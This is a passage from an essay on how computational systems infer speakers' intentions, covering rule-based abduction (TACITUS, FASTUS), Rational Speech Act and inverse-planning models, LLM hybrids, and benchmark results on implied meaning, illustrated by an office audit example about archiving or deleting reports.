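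Even so, TACITUS took 36 hours to process 100 articles. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues (1992) wrote in *SRI International: Description of the FASTUS System* that having to report this was "simply too embarassing". They had also noticed that a fairly simple program from the University of Massachusetts performed well. For the next evaluation, MUC-4, they built FASTUS, which did not try to prove anything.

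FASTUS works through an article in four steps. It first looks for any of 253 trigger words, such as "hostage". It then groups words into short phrases, such as "the newly elected president". Next it matches the phrases against 95 patterns, and finally it merges results that seem to describe the same incident. One pattern looks for a perpetrator, the word "attacked", a person's property, a place, a date and a weapon. Given a report that guerrillas attacked a politician's home in San Salvador five days ago with explosives, FASTUS uses this pattern to fill in the database entry directly.

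In *FASTUS*, Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues (1993) reported that their program achieved 44 per cent recall and 55 per cent precision on 100 new articles. It processed them in under 12 minutes of computing time, after three and a half weeks of work to adapt it to the subject of terrorism. Only General Electric's system did significantly better, after more than five years of development. The gap between the FASTUS and TACITUS scores is large, although the comparison is rough because the scores come from different years and articles.

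The result is weaker evidence against abduction than it looks. Appelt and colleagues explain that only about a tenth of the text mattered for the task, the answers had to fit a fixed form, and the writer's goals were "of no interest". FASTUS succeeded because the task didn't require working out what a writer was trying to do. For the same reason, TACITUS's modest scores are little evidence of how well it would have recovered intentions. Its developers pointed out that the articles consisted almost entirely of plain statements, so they contained no requests to the program.

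One of FASTUS's mistakes illustrates encapsulation. An article mentioned an attack on the home of Francisco Merino, the vice president-elect of El Salvador, and a driver who had escaped unhurt from another attack. FASTUS merged the two incidents and identified Merino as the driver. The system had Merino's title and the information that drivers and vice presidents-elect are different people, but the title was in a table that the check for contradictions didn't use.

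### The rules the audit would need

Taken together, these programs show that explicit rules can carry out abduction, provided the relevant knowledge is somewhere the rules can use it. The obstacles were writing the knowledge, setting the weights and controlling the search. All three reappear in the audit example, even on a small scale. A program along Appelt and Pollack's lines might start with four rules, here with invented weights:

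- If the manager wants the reports deleted (0.8), she tells someone to clear them out.
- If the manager wants the reports archived (0.9), she tells someone to clear them out.
- If keeping the reports serves no purpose (0.6) and could cause trouble (0.6), she wants them deleted.
- If the firm must keep the reports (0.6) and they are in the way (0.6), she wants them archived.

If her instruction costs 10, the program can explain it by assuming that she wants the reports deleted, which costs 8, or archived, which costs 9, so it chooses deletion. If it then learns that the firm must keep the reports, it can explain why she would want them archived by assuming only that they are in the way, which costs 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Archiving now costs less than deletion, so a single fact has reversed the result, as it did with Bayes' rule. But the logic doesn't determine which weights are right, and if the programmer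 had set the weight for deletion at 0.5 instead of 0.8, deletion would cost 5 and the program would still choose it.

The program also has to work out that the firm must keep the reports, from only an email from the legal department. It needs rules that the legal department can give such an order, that the order covers these reports, that it lasts until the tax inquiry ends, and that an inquiry is still open if nobody has announced its end. Each rule has exceptions. A later email might withdraw the order, or scans might be enough to satisfy it. The manager might not have read the email, in which case she may want the reports deleted, and the assistant should tell her about the order before doing anything. The program would need further rules about who has read what, and what to do when someone wants something she wouldn't want if she knew more.

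TACITUS had a way to keep such a list finite. Hobbs and colleagues let rule writers add one condition, labelled "etc", to stand for everything the rule left out. They used it to write a rule that a fluid with certain other properties is lubricating oil, without listing those properties. The program can never prove the "etc" condition, but it can always assume it at a penalty. Someone writing the audit rules could likewise state that an order from the legal department means the firm must keep the reports, other things being equal.

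This lets the program reach a conclusion without a complete list of exceptions, but it doesn't help the program recognise an exception. The penalty for assuming "other things being equal" stays the same when a pipe bursts above the storeroom, unless someone has written a rule about pipes. A programmer could add that rule, but each new rule needs weights that work with all the existing ones and gives the program more to search.

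In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to solve the problem by starting Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Decades later, with millions of statements entered, its staff were still adding more. Understanding office requests takes much less knowledge than the whole of common sense, and a few hundred rules might be enough for routine ones. But the manager's instruction may depend on something that happened that morning, and somebody must already have written the rule that makes it relevant.

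## Probabilistic models and hybrids of rules and learned parts

In 1988 the developers of TACITUS couldn't say exactly what their weights measured, so they set them by intuition. Other researchers have kept an explicit structure but used probabilities, which have a definite meaning and are therefore easier to test against evidence. Someone could find out how often managers say "clear out" when they want to get rid of files, and could compare a program's conclusions with those of human listeners. The mathematics can stay similar. If the penalty for an assumption is the negative logarithm of its probability, adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the explanation with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable one.

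### What else the speaker could have said

The best-known model of this kind is the Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman proposed in 2012. A listener in this model considers both what the speaker said and what she could have said instead. Suppose the assistant asks whether the old reports have scans, and the manager replies, "Some of them do." That would be true even if they all had scans, but most people would take her to mean that some don't.

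*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model in three equations. Here s is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, P(s) is the prior probability of the state, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false.

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

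Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

The literal listener is an imaginary hearer who only rules out the states in which the utterance would be false. The speaker prefers utterances that would make this hearer confident of the truth, and C(u) penalizes utterances that are long or awkward. The number α, her "rationality", determines how reliably she picks the best utterance. The pragmatic listener assumes the speaker behaves this way and uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from her utterance.

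Suppose the manager could have answered only "some" or "all", neither utterance has a cost, both states are equally likely beforehand, and α is 1. She then chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the true state after hearing it.

| | Some but not all have scans | All have scans |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
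| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If all the reports have scans, "all" would make the literal listener certain of that, while "some" would leave the probability at 0.5, so the speaker says "all" twice as often as "some". If only some have scans, she has to say "some". A speaker who knows that scans are missing is therefore three times as likely to say "some" as one who knows that every report has them, and hearing "some" raises the probability of "some but not all" from 0.5 to 0.75. With α at 4, it would rise to 0.94.

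A strong prior can outweigh this inference. If the assistant was 90 per cent sure that all the reports had scans, hearing "some" lowers that to 75 per cent, so "all" is still more likely.

The speaker's equation also captures part of an older theory. In 1975 Grice explained implicatures by supposing that speakers follow certain "maxims". They tell the truth (Quality), give enough information but not too much (Quantity), stay relevant (Relation), and speak clearly and briefly (Manner). Scontras and colleagues point out that the equation combines three of these. When all states are equally likely beforehand, it becomes

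S₁(u | s) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × (1 / number of states where u is true)^α × e^(−αC(u))

The first factor rules out false statements, the second favours specific ones, and the third penalises those that take more effort to say. The basic model has no factor for relevance, but in later versions the listener can reason about which question the speaker was trying to answer.

### The audit in numbers

Suppose the manager could have said "delete", "archive" or "clear out". In the model, a literal listener would understand the first two exactly and would divide "clear out" evenly between deletion and archiving. With α at 1, a manager who wants deletion says "clear out" one time in three, and so does a manager who wants archiving. The assistant therefore learns nothing from the phrase about which she wants.

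The result changes if she is reluctant to use one of the alternatives, as she might be to write "delete" just before an audit. If that reluctance cuts the word's weight in her choice to a third, she will say "clear out" 60 per cent of the time when she wants deletion. The figure for archiving stays at 33 per cent, rounded here to 30 for simplicity. Only the ratio of the two figures matters in Bayes' rule, and 60 to 30 is the same ratio as the invented 40 to 20 in the first audit calculation, so the results are the same. With equal priors, the probability of deletion is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67. If the legal department's email lowers the prior for deletion to 0.1, the probability is 0.06 / 0.33, or about 0.18. Her words double the odds of deletion, whatever the assistant believed beforehand, while the email divides those odds by nine. But nothing in Bayes' rule connects a message about a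 tax inquiry with a shelf of reports. Whoever lowered the prior to 0.1 had already made that connection, so the frame problem remains in the choice of prior.

### Working backwards from actions

People also reveal what they want by what they do. Inverse planning, which Blokpoel and van Rooij studied, looks for the goals that would make someone's actions sensible. As *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* explains, it does this by running a planner backwards, one that simulates what a roughly rational person would do. A common formula for roughly rational choice is

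P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by way of that action)

where β, like α, measures how reliably the person chooses well.

Suppose the manager picks up a box of reports and turns left out of her office. Going left, she would reach the shredder in two minutes and the archive in four. Going right, the times are reversed. With β at 1 per minute, someone heading for the shredder turns left 88 per cent of the time, and someone heading for the archive only 12 per cent. If her words and her route each depend only on what she wants, the assistant can multiply both likelihoods by the prior. Even with the prior of 0.1, the probability of deletion is now 0.62, so the assistant might reasonably wonder whether she has read the email.

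Experiments suggest that people also combine prior expectations with what they see. In *What Are They Up To?*, a study of how people recognise intentions from movements, the interaction between the two depended on the type of intention.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a program called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both her words and her actions. It assumes that she has a plan for herself and her assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps. For each goal she might have, the program works out such a plan, then multiplies the goal's prior probability by the likelihood of her actions and the likelihood of her words given that plan. A language model supplies the likelihood of her words, for example by estimating how likely she is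 to say "Can you pass me the blue key?" if the step she has in mind is that the assistant hands her that key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made CLIPS update its beliefs only on what the person does. The plan also includes the assistant's actions, so a program that updated on those too could infer from its own inactivity that the person must want something that needs no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game where a person and a robot collect coloured gems, often from behind locked doors that need a key of the same colour. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and only her movements indicate which one would help her. One hundred people each looked at 15 problems, judged which gems the person might be after, and chose how the robot should help. The table shows the correlation between each method's answers and the average human answers, where 1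 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | Which gem she wants | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Same program, words only | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Same program, actions only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V, prompted directly | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The typical participant's answers correlated with the average at 0.85 and 0.87, so CLIPS matched the average better than most individuals did. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, did badly. But it saw only the last frame of each animation, and OpenAI has long since replaced it, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

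CLIPS can also act before settling on a single goal, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it still considers possible. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. In the audit, suppose that archiving by mistake would waste an hour and deleting by mistake would waste 50. If the probability that deletion was intended is 0.62, deleting would waste 19 hours on average and archiving 0.62 hours, so the assistant should archive even though deletion is the more likely intention.

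The game tests how well a program combines evidence, but not whether it can find it. CLIPS was told in advance that the goal was one of four gems, gave them equal priors, and had all the relevant information about the board. It also checked every goal in turn, which becomes impossible when there are too many. The game includes only events that a programmer has written into it, so something like a burst pipe can't happen unless someone adds it.

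### Letting a language model suggest the meanings

The Rational Speech Act model has the same limitation, since a researcher must list the possible meanings and utterances. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, used language models to produce these lists. Their most ambitious program explains a speaker's behaviour in terms of which of Grice's maxims she has broken, and why. In one of their stories, someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The program uses four steps to choose among four interpretations, two of which are that the performance was dull and that Alex sang a song.

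1. A language model checks a list of assumptions based on the maxims, such as that the answer is relevant, and picks out those that Betsy's answer violates.
2. The program scores each violation by log [P(violation | answer) / P(violation)], using probabilities from a language model, and keeps the one with the highest score.
3. The language model suggests four things Betsy might be trying to convey, given that violation.
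4. The language model matches each suggestion to one of the four interpretations, and the program takes a majority vote.

Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote 24 stories, each with five versions of the crucial remark, making 120 items, and collected answers from 285 people. They added 20 stories, with human answers, from an earlier study. For comparison, they gave the same language models each story and the four options in a single prompt.

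Averaged over three language models, the program chose the intended interpretation more often than the single prompt did, and its pattern of answers was closer to people's. The benefit was large with GPT-3.5-turbo and smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, the program was no more accurate or human-like than the single prompt. GPT-4o is an old model by 2026, so an explicit procedure of this kind may not help current models either.

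The maxims also did not account for most of the benefit. A version without them, in which the language model generated interpretations and the program took a vote, still beat the single prompt on average. A version that replaced them with irrelevant assumptions, such as that the answer is relevant to building a house, did too. The language model was also poor at applying the maxims. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled nearly every remark as violating nearly every maxim, while people found far fewer violations.

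It was better at suggesting interpretations. In a separate test, 108 people rated its suggestions about as natural as the intended interpretations the researchers wrote. That result is shaky because 83 per cent of the raters failed an attention check, although excluding them didn't change the overall pattern.

Explicitly comparing wordings helped more in another of their experiments. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests that Bart didn't simply shoot the sheriff, because the speaker could then have said "killed". With a single prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo almost always chose the ordinary killing. A program that made the model suggest simpler wordings, and then ruled out any meaning the speaker could have expressed more simply, chose the unusual meaning about 80 per cent of the time. However, the program was right only about 80 per cent of the time on the plain "killed" sentences, where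 the single prompt made almost no mistakes.

### Building a model for each problem

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, go further and let a language model decide what the calculation should be about. They present this as a possible answer to the frame problem. A person can't reason over everything she knows, so they propose that she picks out what seems relevant, builds a small temporary model from it, and reasons carefully within that model. If K is everything she knows and M is the small model, the hope is that

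P(answer | problem, K) ≈ P(answer | M)

The language model first translates the observations and questions into code that refers to quantities it hasn't yet defined. It then describes the background facts that might matter and how they depend on one another, and turns this description into a short probabilistic program. At each stage it produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Standard Bayesian inference then calculates the answer.

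For the audit, such a system might write a program with variables for the tax inquiry, the retention rules and the space in the meeting room. If a pipe bursts above the storeroom, the system can write a new program with a variable for water damage, even if nobody planned for one. But if the language model leaves out the legal department's email, the system will calculate correctly from a wrong model of the situation.

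Wong and colleagues tested this on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants estimated things like an athlete's strength and who would win the next match. For the hardest experiment, the researchers asked other people for new details that would change their predictions, and added these to the stories. The hybrid matched human judgments better than the same language model did alone, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first. This experiment is the closest of these to Fodor's problem, because the programmers didn't know which facts would matter. But sport is a narrow subject, and most readers of the stories know roughly what can affect a race.

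### Putting the comparison inside the language model

A language model can also learn to compare alternatives without a separate program. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had language models write their own practice questions about implied meaning and answer them by considering what the speaker would have said if she had meant something else. They then trained the models on those answers without the instruction to make the comparison, so that the models would learn to make it unprompted. Average accuracy on three tests rose by about 5.4 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 5.5 for one with 14 billion. Similar training without the comparison also helped, but less. On one test, the smaller model went from 73 per cent to 78 without the comparison and to 80 with it. A difference that small on a single test could be due to chance, but Park and colleagues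 found the same advantage across several tests and models.

So a system can do the reasoning that the Rational Speech Act equations describe without using the equations. It is less clear whether a language model can do inverse planning on its own. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models formal descriptions of planning problems, some of a person's goals, and the plan she expected a robot to follow, then asked them to work out her other goals. The best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, found all the hidden goals without adding false ones in 15 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of problem.

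The input already contained all the information, so those failures didn't come from trouble retrieving some distant fact. Some may have been unavoidable, because a plan's side effects can look like its goals. Sikes and Sreedharan also didn't run an inverse-planning program on the same problems, so their results don't show that one would have done better.

### What this means for modules

The hybrids show that a system of specialised parts can infer intentions, provided one part supplies broad, learned knowledge of what might be relevant. This partly supports both sides of the argument about modules.

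If "module" means an encapsulated component, Fodor's argument against encapsulated systems still holds for these hybrids. The part that applies Bayes' rule can use only the numbers and variables it receives, so it can't find the legal department's email by itself. Fodor said that a mind made of modules would need some less modular mechanism to decide what goes where, and in these programs the language model does that job.

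But Fodor also thought that nobody had any idea how a computational system could find what was relevant, and that neural networks were hopeless. A language model that suggests sensible interpretations of Betsy's remark, or lists the factors that might affect a canoe race, is evidence against that pessimism. People who define modules by their function, as Barrett and Kurzban do, never required every part to have a narrow store of information, so for them a working hybrid is a modular system.

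The evidence is mixed on whether the explicit part does anything important. If the language model has already lowered the prior for deletion from 0.5 to 0.1 because of the email, it has arguably done the difficult part of the interpretation, and only simple arithmetic remains. The GPT-4o results support this view, since removing the explicit procedure made no difference. In the sports experiments, however, the language model did worse without the probabilistic program. One plausible explanation is that interpreting Betsy's remark takes a single good guess, while predicting a race requires weighing many pieces of evidence consistently. The audit could be either kind of problem. A good guess may be enough if the email is the only evidence, but the arithmetic becomes easier to get wrong when there is also a route down the corridor, a half-finished set of scans and a shortage of space to consider.

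The manager can also check an explicit structure. She could see in the program that deletion has a prior of 0.1 because of the email, and reply that the legal department withdrew the order yesterday. She can correct that number without understanding the language model, but she can't see why the model produced 0.1 rather than 0.3, or what it left out.

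## Controlled tests of language models on implied meaning

Researchers can't easily read a language model's reasons from its parameters, so they mostly judge its grasp of intentions by its answers. They give the model and human participants the same short stories, in which someone means more than she says, and ask what she meant.

### How a test item works

A typical item has a story, a remark and several possible readings of the remark. In an invented example, the auditors arrive on Friday. On Wednesday, Priya asks Tom how sorting the old reports is going, and he replies, "I've found a very nice box for them." The model has to choose the reading that matches what Tom means.

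| Answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| He has hardly started. | Intended |
| He has found an attractive box. | Literal |
| He wants Priya to sort the reports. | Non-literal but wrong |
| The auditors keep their reports in boxes. | Associative |
| He is going on holiday. | Unrelated |

Tom tells Priya much less than she asked for. He would presumably have mentioned any progress, so the first answer is the best. The wrong answers are meant to show what kind of mistake a model makes. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test in English and Mandarin Chinese, sorts mistakes into the four kinds in the table. A model that picks the second answer has taken Tom's words literally, while one that picks the fourth may only have matched words in the answer to words in the story.

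The answer key is the item writer's opinion, and someone who knows Tom might think he really is proud of the box. Researchers therefore also test people on the same items. If people choose the intended answer 85 per cent of the time, a model that scores 85 per cent agrees with the writer about as often as a person does, though it may disagree on different items.

### From pronouns to irony

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test based on Winograd's sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators. Each problem has two versions, which differ by a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque hoped that only a program with common sense could solve both. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar problems were scoring above 90 per cent, but still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. In 2022 Laura Ruis and colleagues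 tested models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Many models did little better than guessing, but those trained to follow instructions scored much higher. Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of implied meanings and found that models trailed people most on humour, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims.

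Much of that gap has since closed. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, adapted the irony, metaphor and humour items from Hu's set into Slovene, and GPT-5 got 99 per cent of them right. In adapting one item, they replaced a mother's description of her son's new girlfriend as "100% polyester" with the remark that the girl is "playing blind mice", a Slovene idiom for being insincere.

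### Recent scores

Brglez and Vintar's larger test, SloPragEval, is harder. In each of its 300 stories, someone either breaks one of Grice's four maxims or speaks literally. Fifty-seven people answered 50 items each, and the models answered the 240 items whose answers Brglez and Vintar have kept private. The table gives the share of correct answers when the instructions were in Slovene. GPT-5-chat is a version of GPT-5 for conversation.

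| Kind of remark | People | GPT-5-chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks Quality (irony, metaphor) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Breaks Quantity (says too little or too much) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Breaks Relation (seems beside the point) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Breaks Manner (obscure or long-winded) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Literal | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With English instructions, GPT-5-chat scored 0.83 and GPT-5 scored 0.82. Both scores are close to people's overall, but GPT-5 is 15 points behind people on Quantity. To understand a remark that says too little, a listener has to consider what the speaker could have said instead, a comparison made explicit in the Rational Speech Act model. The meaning of the omission isn't always clear. In one item, a woman who lives in a city spends her holiday in a forest cabin. When a friend asks how it was, she says, "It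 was so green." She might be delighted, or she might be unable to think of anything better to say.

These scores are poor evidence of progress over time. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus had already scored 0.85 on the English version of the same test and 0.87 on the Korean one. Brglez and Vintar also can't rule out that the original items were in the models' training data, in which case the scores might partly reflect memorized answers.

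PILAPS includes newer models and compares short stories written for the test with longer stretches of dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. The next table averages Cao and colleagues' percentages for humour, irony and broken maxims, the three subjects that both kinds of material cover.

| | Written items, English | TV dialogue, English | TV dialogue, Chinese |
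|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 99 | 87 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86 | 71 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 51 | 59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68 | 41 | 23 |
| People | not tested | 77 | 83 |

All eight models in the study did worse on the dialogue than on the written items, so high scores on short, tidy stories probably overstate how well a model follows a conversation. But Gemini-3.5-Flash, which Google released in 2026, beat the human average in both languages. That average comes from only ten people per language, all from the University of Cambridge. The scripts may also have been in the models' training data, since Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue. But they also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

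The most common mistake was to take a remark literally. Literal answers made up 79 per cent of all mistakes on the written English items. For irony in the Chinese dialogue, they made up 76 per cent of the models' mistakes but only 15 per cent of people's. The figures for models pool all eight, and the smaller ones made most of the mistakes. A small model is therefore more likely to take a request such as "Could you close the door?" as a question and just answer "Yes".

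### The same words in different situations

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation around it. When a father sternly asks his daughter, who is playing a video game, "Have you done your homework?", he is telling her to stop playing and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same thing, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. Each item offers five meanings, and the wrong ones are plausible readings of the same question in other situations, so nobody can reliably find the right answer from the question alone.

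On 400 hard items, people averaged 0.88. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 0.62, although the paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's score as 76 per cent.

The way Arai and Ren chose the items exaggerates this gap. GPT-4o wrote each situation and its intended meaning, and Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed about the meaning. They picked the hard items partly because models and people disagreed about them, or because people rejected the intended meaning. On one hard subset, people chose the intended meaning only 27 per cent of the time. Models with tendencies similar to GPT-4o's would do badly on such items. On the full set of validated items, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent.

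Arai and Ren found that models often erred by giving too much weight to a single detail and attributing unkind motives that people didn't see. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model gave too much weight to the word "confidently" and chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model that makes this kind of error might conclude that the manager is hiding something because she wants the reports gone *before* the audit.

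Arai and Ren's models read too much into remarks, whereas Cao and colleagues' models read too little. The difference may come from the test items. Most of the DRInQ answers are non-literal, so a mistake usually means picking the wrong non-literal meaning, while the PILAPS items that Cao and colleagues used to classify mistakes typically offer a tempting literal answer. The models also differed, since half of those in PILAPS were small. A model can evidently avoid literal readings and still misunderstand what someone meant.

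### Telling a model about Grice

A model might fail these tests because it can't infer implied meaning, or because it can but doesn't. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models 520 items of the kind Hu's team had used. In some runs, the prompt briefly summarized Grice's theory or Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory and instructed the model to reason using that theory.

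Sato and colleagues found that the summary of Grice raised accuracy for every model they tested, by between 3.2 and 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. GPT-4o scored higher with this summary than people had. The summary of relevance theory helped nearly as much in most cases. Sato and colleagues suggest that the summary of Grice helped more only because the models' training data contained more about him.

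The researchers also tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would improve the scores. Telling models to think in line with graph theory or another well-known but irrelevant theory tended to lower them. The team also invented a theory called "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", in which the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are. No description of an invented or irrelevant theory helped as much as the full summaries of the real ones. But when the prompt only named a theory, the distance theory often worked better than a real one. So the content of Grice's theory seems to matter, but part of the benefit may come from any prompt that makes a model think about interpretation.

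All the models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. Cao and colleagues asked models to consider the speaker's mental state before answering. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's average score in English from 67 to 71 per cent but lowered Gemini-3.5-Flash's from 93 to 92. It also led all the models to make fewer literal mistakes, though the less literal answers were not always correct.

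In Hota and Jokinen's experiments (*Implicature in Interaction*, 2025), participants rated a model's replies as better and more relevant when its prompt drew attention to what the user was implying.

### Tests of abduction

Tests of implied meaning require abduction, which other tests examine without involving a speaker. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues ran models on several tasks that involve choosing the best explanation from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models and for people.

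| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how one everyday event led to another (ART) | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Link cause and effect (e-CARE) | 87.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Solve a detective puzzle (True Detective) | 39.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Solve a murder story (MuSR) | 68.0 | 60.8 | 92.1 |

Both models come close to people on the first two tasks, which take only a few sentences to describe. They are far behind on the murder stories, where the clues are scattered through a longer text and the reader has to combine them. The audit is more like the murder stories, because the tax inquiry, the legal department's email and the manager's instruction would probably reach the assistant on different days. However, Salimi and colleagues gave every model one direct instruction per task, so a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning might have raised the scores.

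They also tested medical diagnosis. GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it had a list to rank, but only 63 per cent of the time when it had to come up with the diseases itself. The scoring differed somewhat between the two, but a drop that large suggests that thinking of the right explanation is harder for the model than recognising it. Nearly every test in this section provides the possible meanings, so a model could do well on them and still never think of moving the reports out of the meeting room.

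#### Abduction against deduction

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared abduction with deduction using the same sentences. In the deductive version of one item, everything in the bag was white and these balls were in the bag, so the balls are white. In the abductive version, everything in the bag was white and these balls are white, so perhaps they were in the bag. With no examples, GPT-4 got 72 per cent of the deductive items right but only 42 per cent of the abductive ones. With eight worked examples, it scored 96 per cent on deduction and 29 per cent on abduction. Llama-3-70B, the best model on abduction, scored 85 per cent on deduction and 75 per cent on abduction with examples.

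The abductive scores look worse than they should because of how Abe and colleagues defined a correct answer. In half of their abductive items, the right choice was "Neither is a good explanation." For example, suppose that everything white was in the bag, and these balls are white. Then the balls must have been in the bag. But that doesn't explain why they are white, because the rule allows the bag to hold things of any colour. Abe and colleagues therefore count "they were in the bag" as wrong.

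When given no examples, GPT-4 got all 108 items of this kind wrong. It got 90 of the other 108 right, so it scored 83 per cent on the items that had an explanation to find, compared with 100 per cent on the deductive items that had a conclusion to find. Abduction was still harder for it, but the gap was much smaller than in the overall scores. Abe and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and they limited each answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for written reasoning.

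#### A small test of the frame problem

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to test the frame problem directly by asking models to guide someone through a city to a library. Oka listed ten facts, including an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosas in bloom, and asked which should affect the route. The prompt then added that a path had closed and that the person also wanted to take a train to a museum. Several commercial models consistently scored highly.

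The test consists of a single scenario, which 13 models or model versions each answered five times. It also leaves out most of what worried Fodor, because sorting ten listed facts into relevant and irrelevant ones is much easier than finding the one that matters among everything one knows. Most people would easily see that a collapsing building matters more than flowers. A harder test would place the legal department's email among ten thousand others, with no hint that any of them might be relevant.

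### Whether models only reproduce patterns

Salimi and colleagues object more generally that a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model might have constructed and compared explanations, or it might just have learned which answers usually go with which stories.

The simplest form of the objection is that the model has seen the test before. This is a real possibility for the sitcom dialogue and the older English items, but it is less plausible for new items with private answers, unless those items closely resemble the old ones.

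A model might also answer from clues in the wording. If the right answer in a test of irony is usually the opposite of what the speaker said, a model can learn to choose the opposite without working out what the speaker meant. Controlled changes of context help to rule this out. In DRInQ, a model that ignored the situation and always gave a question the same meaning would be right in one kind of situation and wrong in all the others. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on the full set, which would be hard to explain that way, so it must be using the situation somehow.

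But the situations also contain clues. A model could learn that a question asked "sternly" is usually a reprimand, and Arai and Ren's error analysis suggests that models rely heavily on such words. People use them too. A better test would change a plain fact whose importance depends on another fact. The manager's instruction could appear in four versions, as in this invented design.

| | Email: "Keep all reports until the tax inquiry ends" | No email |
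|---|---|---|
| Inquiry still open | Archive | Could be either |
| Inquiry over | Could be either | Could be either |

A model that only associated "keep all reports" with archiving would answer "archive" whenever the email was included. One that combined the two facts would give that answer with much less confidence once the inquiry was over. Even a model that passed could have learned this combination from similar stories, so researchers would need many items about unfamiliar subjects.

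No test could answer another form of the objection, which is that whatever a model does is only pattern matching because it learned to do it from text. But people also learn much of what they know about offices and audits from experience of similar cases. PILAPS gives an example of how much models depend on experience. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67 per cent in English and 71 in Chinese, whereas the average for the four from American companies fell from 66 per cent in English to 56 in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suspect that the languages in the training data explain the difference, though other differences between the models might too.

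The manager needs to know how a system will handle her case when it is unlike anything in the training data. A system that had learned only which answers go with which stories would fail without warning, while one that could work out new explanations might not. Asking a model to explain its choice doesn't show which kind it is, because it may give a reasonable explanation that had nothing to do with the choice.

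### Whether a transformer is encapsulated

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. Attention determines how much each earlier token in the text affects how the model processes the present one. In the standard version, the weight of an earlier token j for the present token i is

wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the lists match well. The model then adds to token i a mixture of information from the earlier tokens, in proportion to their weights. It repeats this in every layer, and each layer performs many such operations side by side.

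A transformer has no rule that excludes any earlier token in advance. If the legal department's email is anywhere in the text, it can affect how the model answers the manager, even though it shares no words with "clear out". So within the text it receives, a transformer comes close to the openness that Fodor called isotropy.
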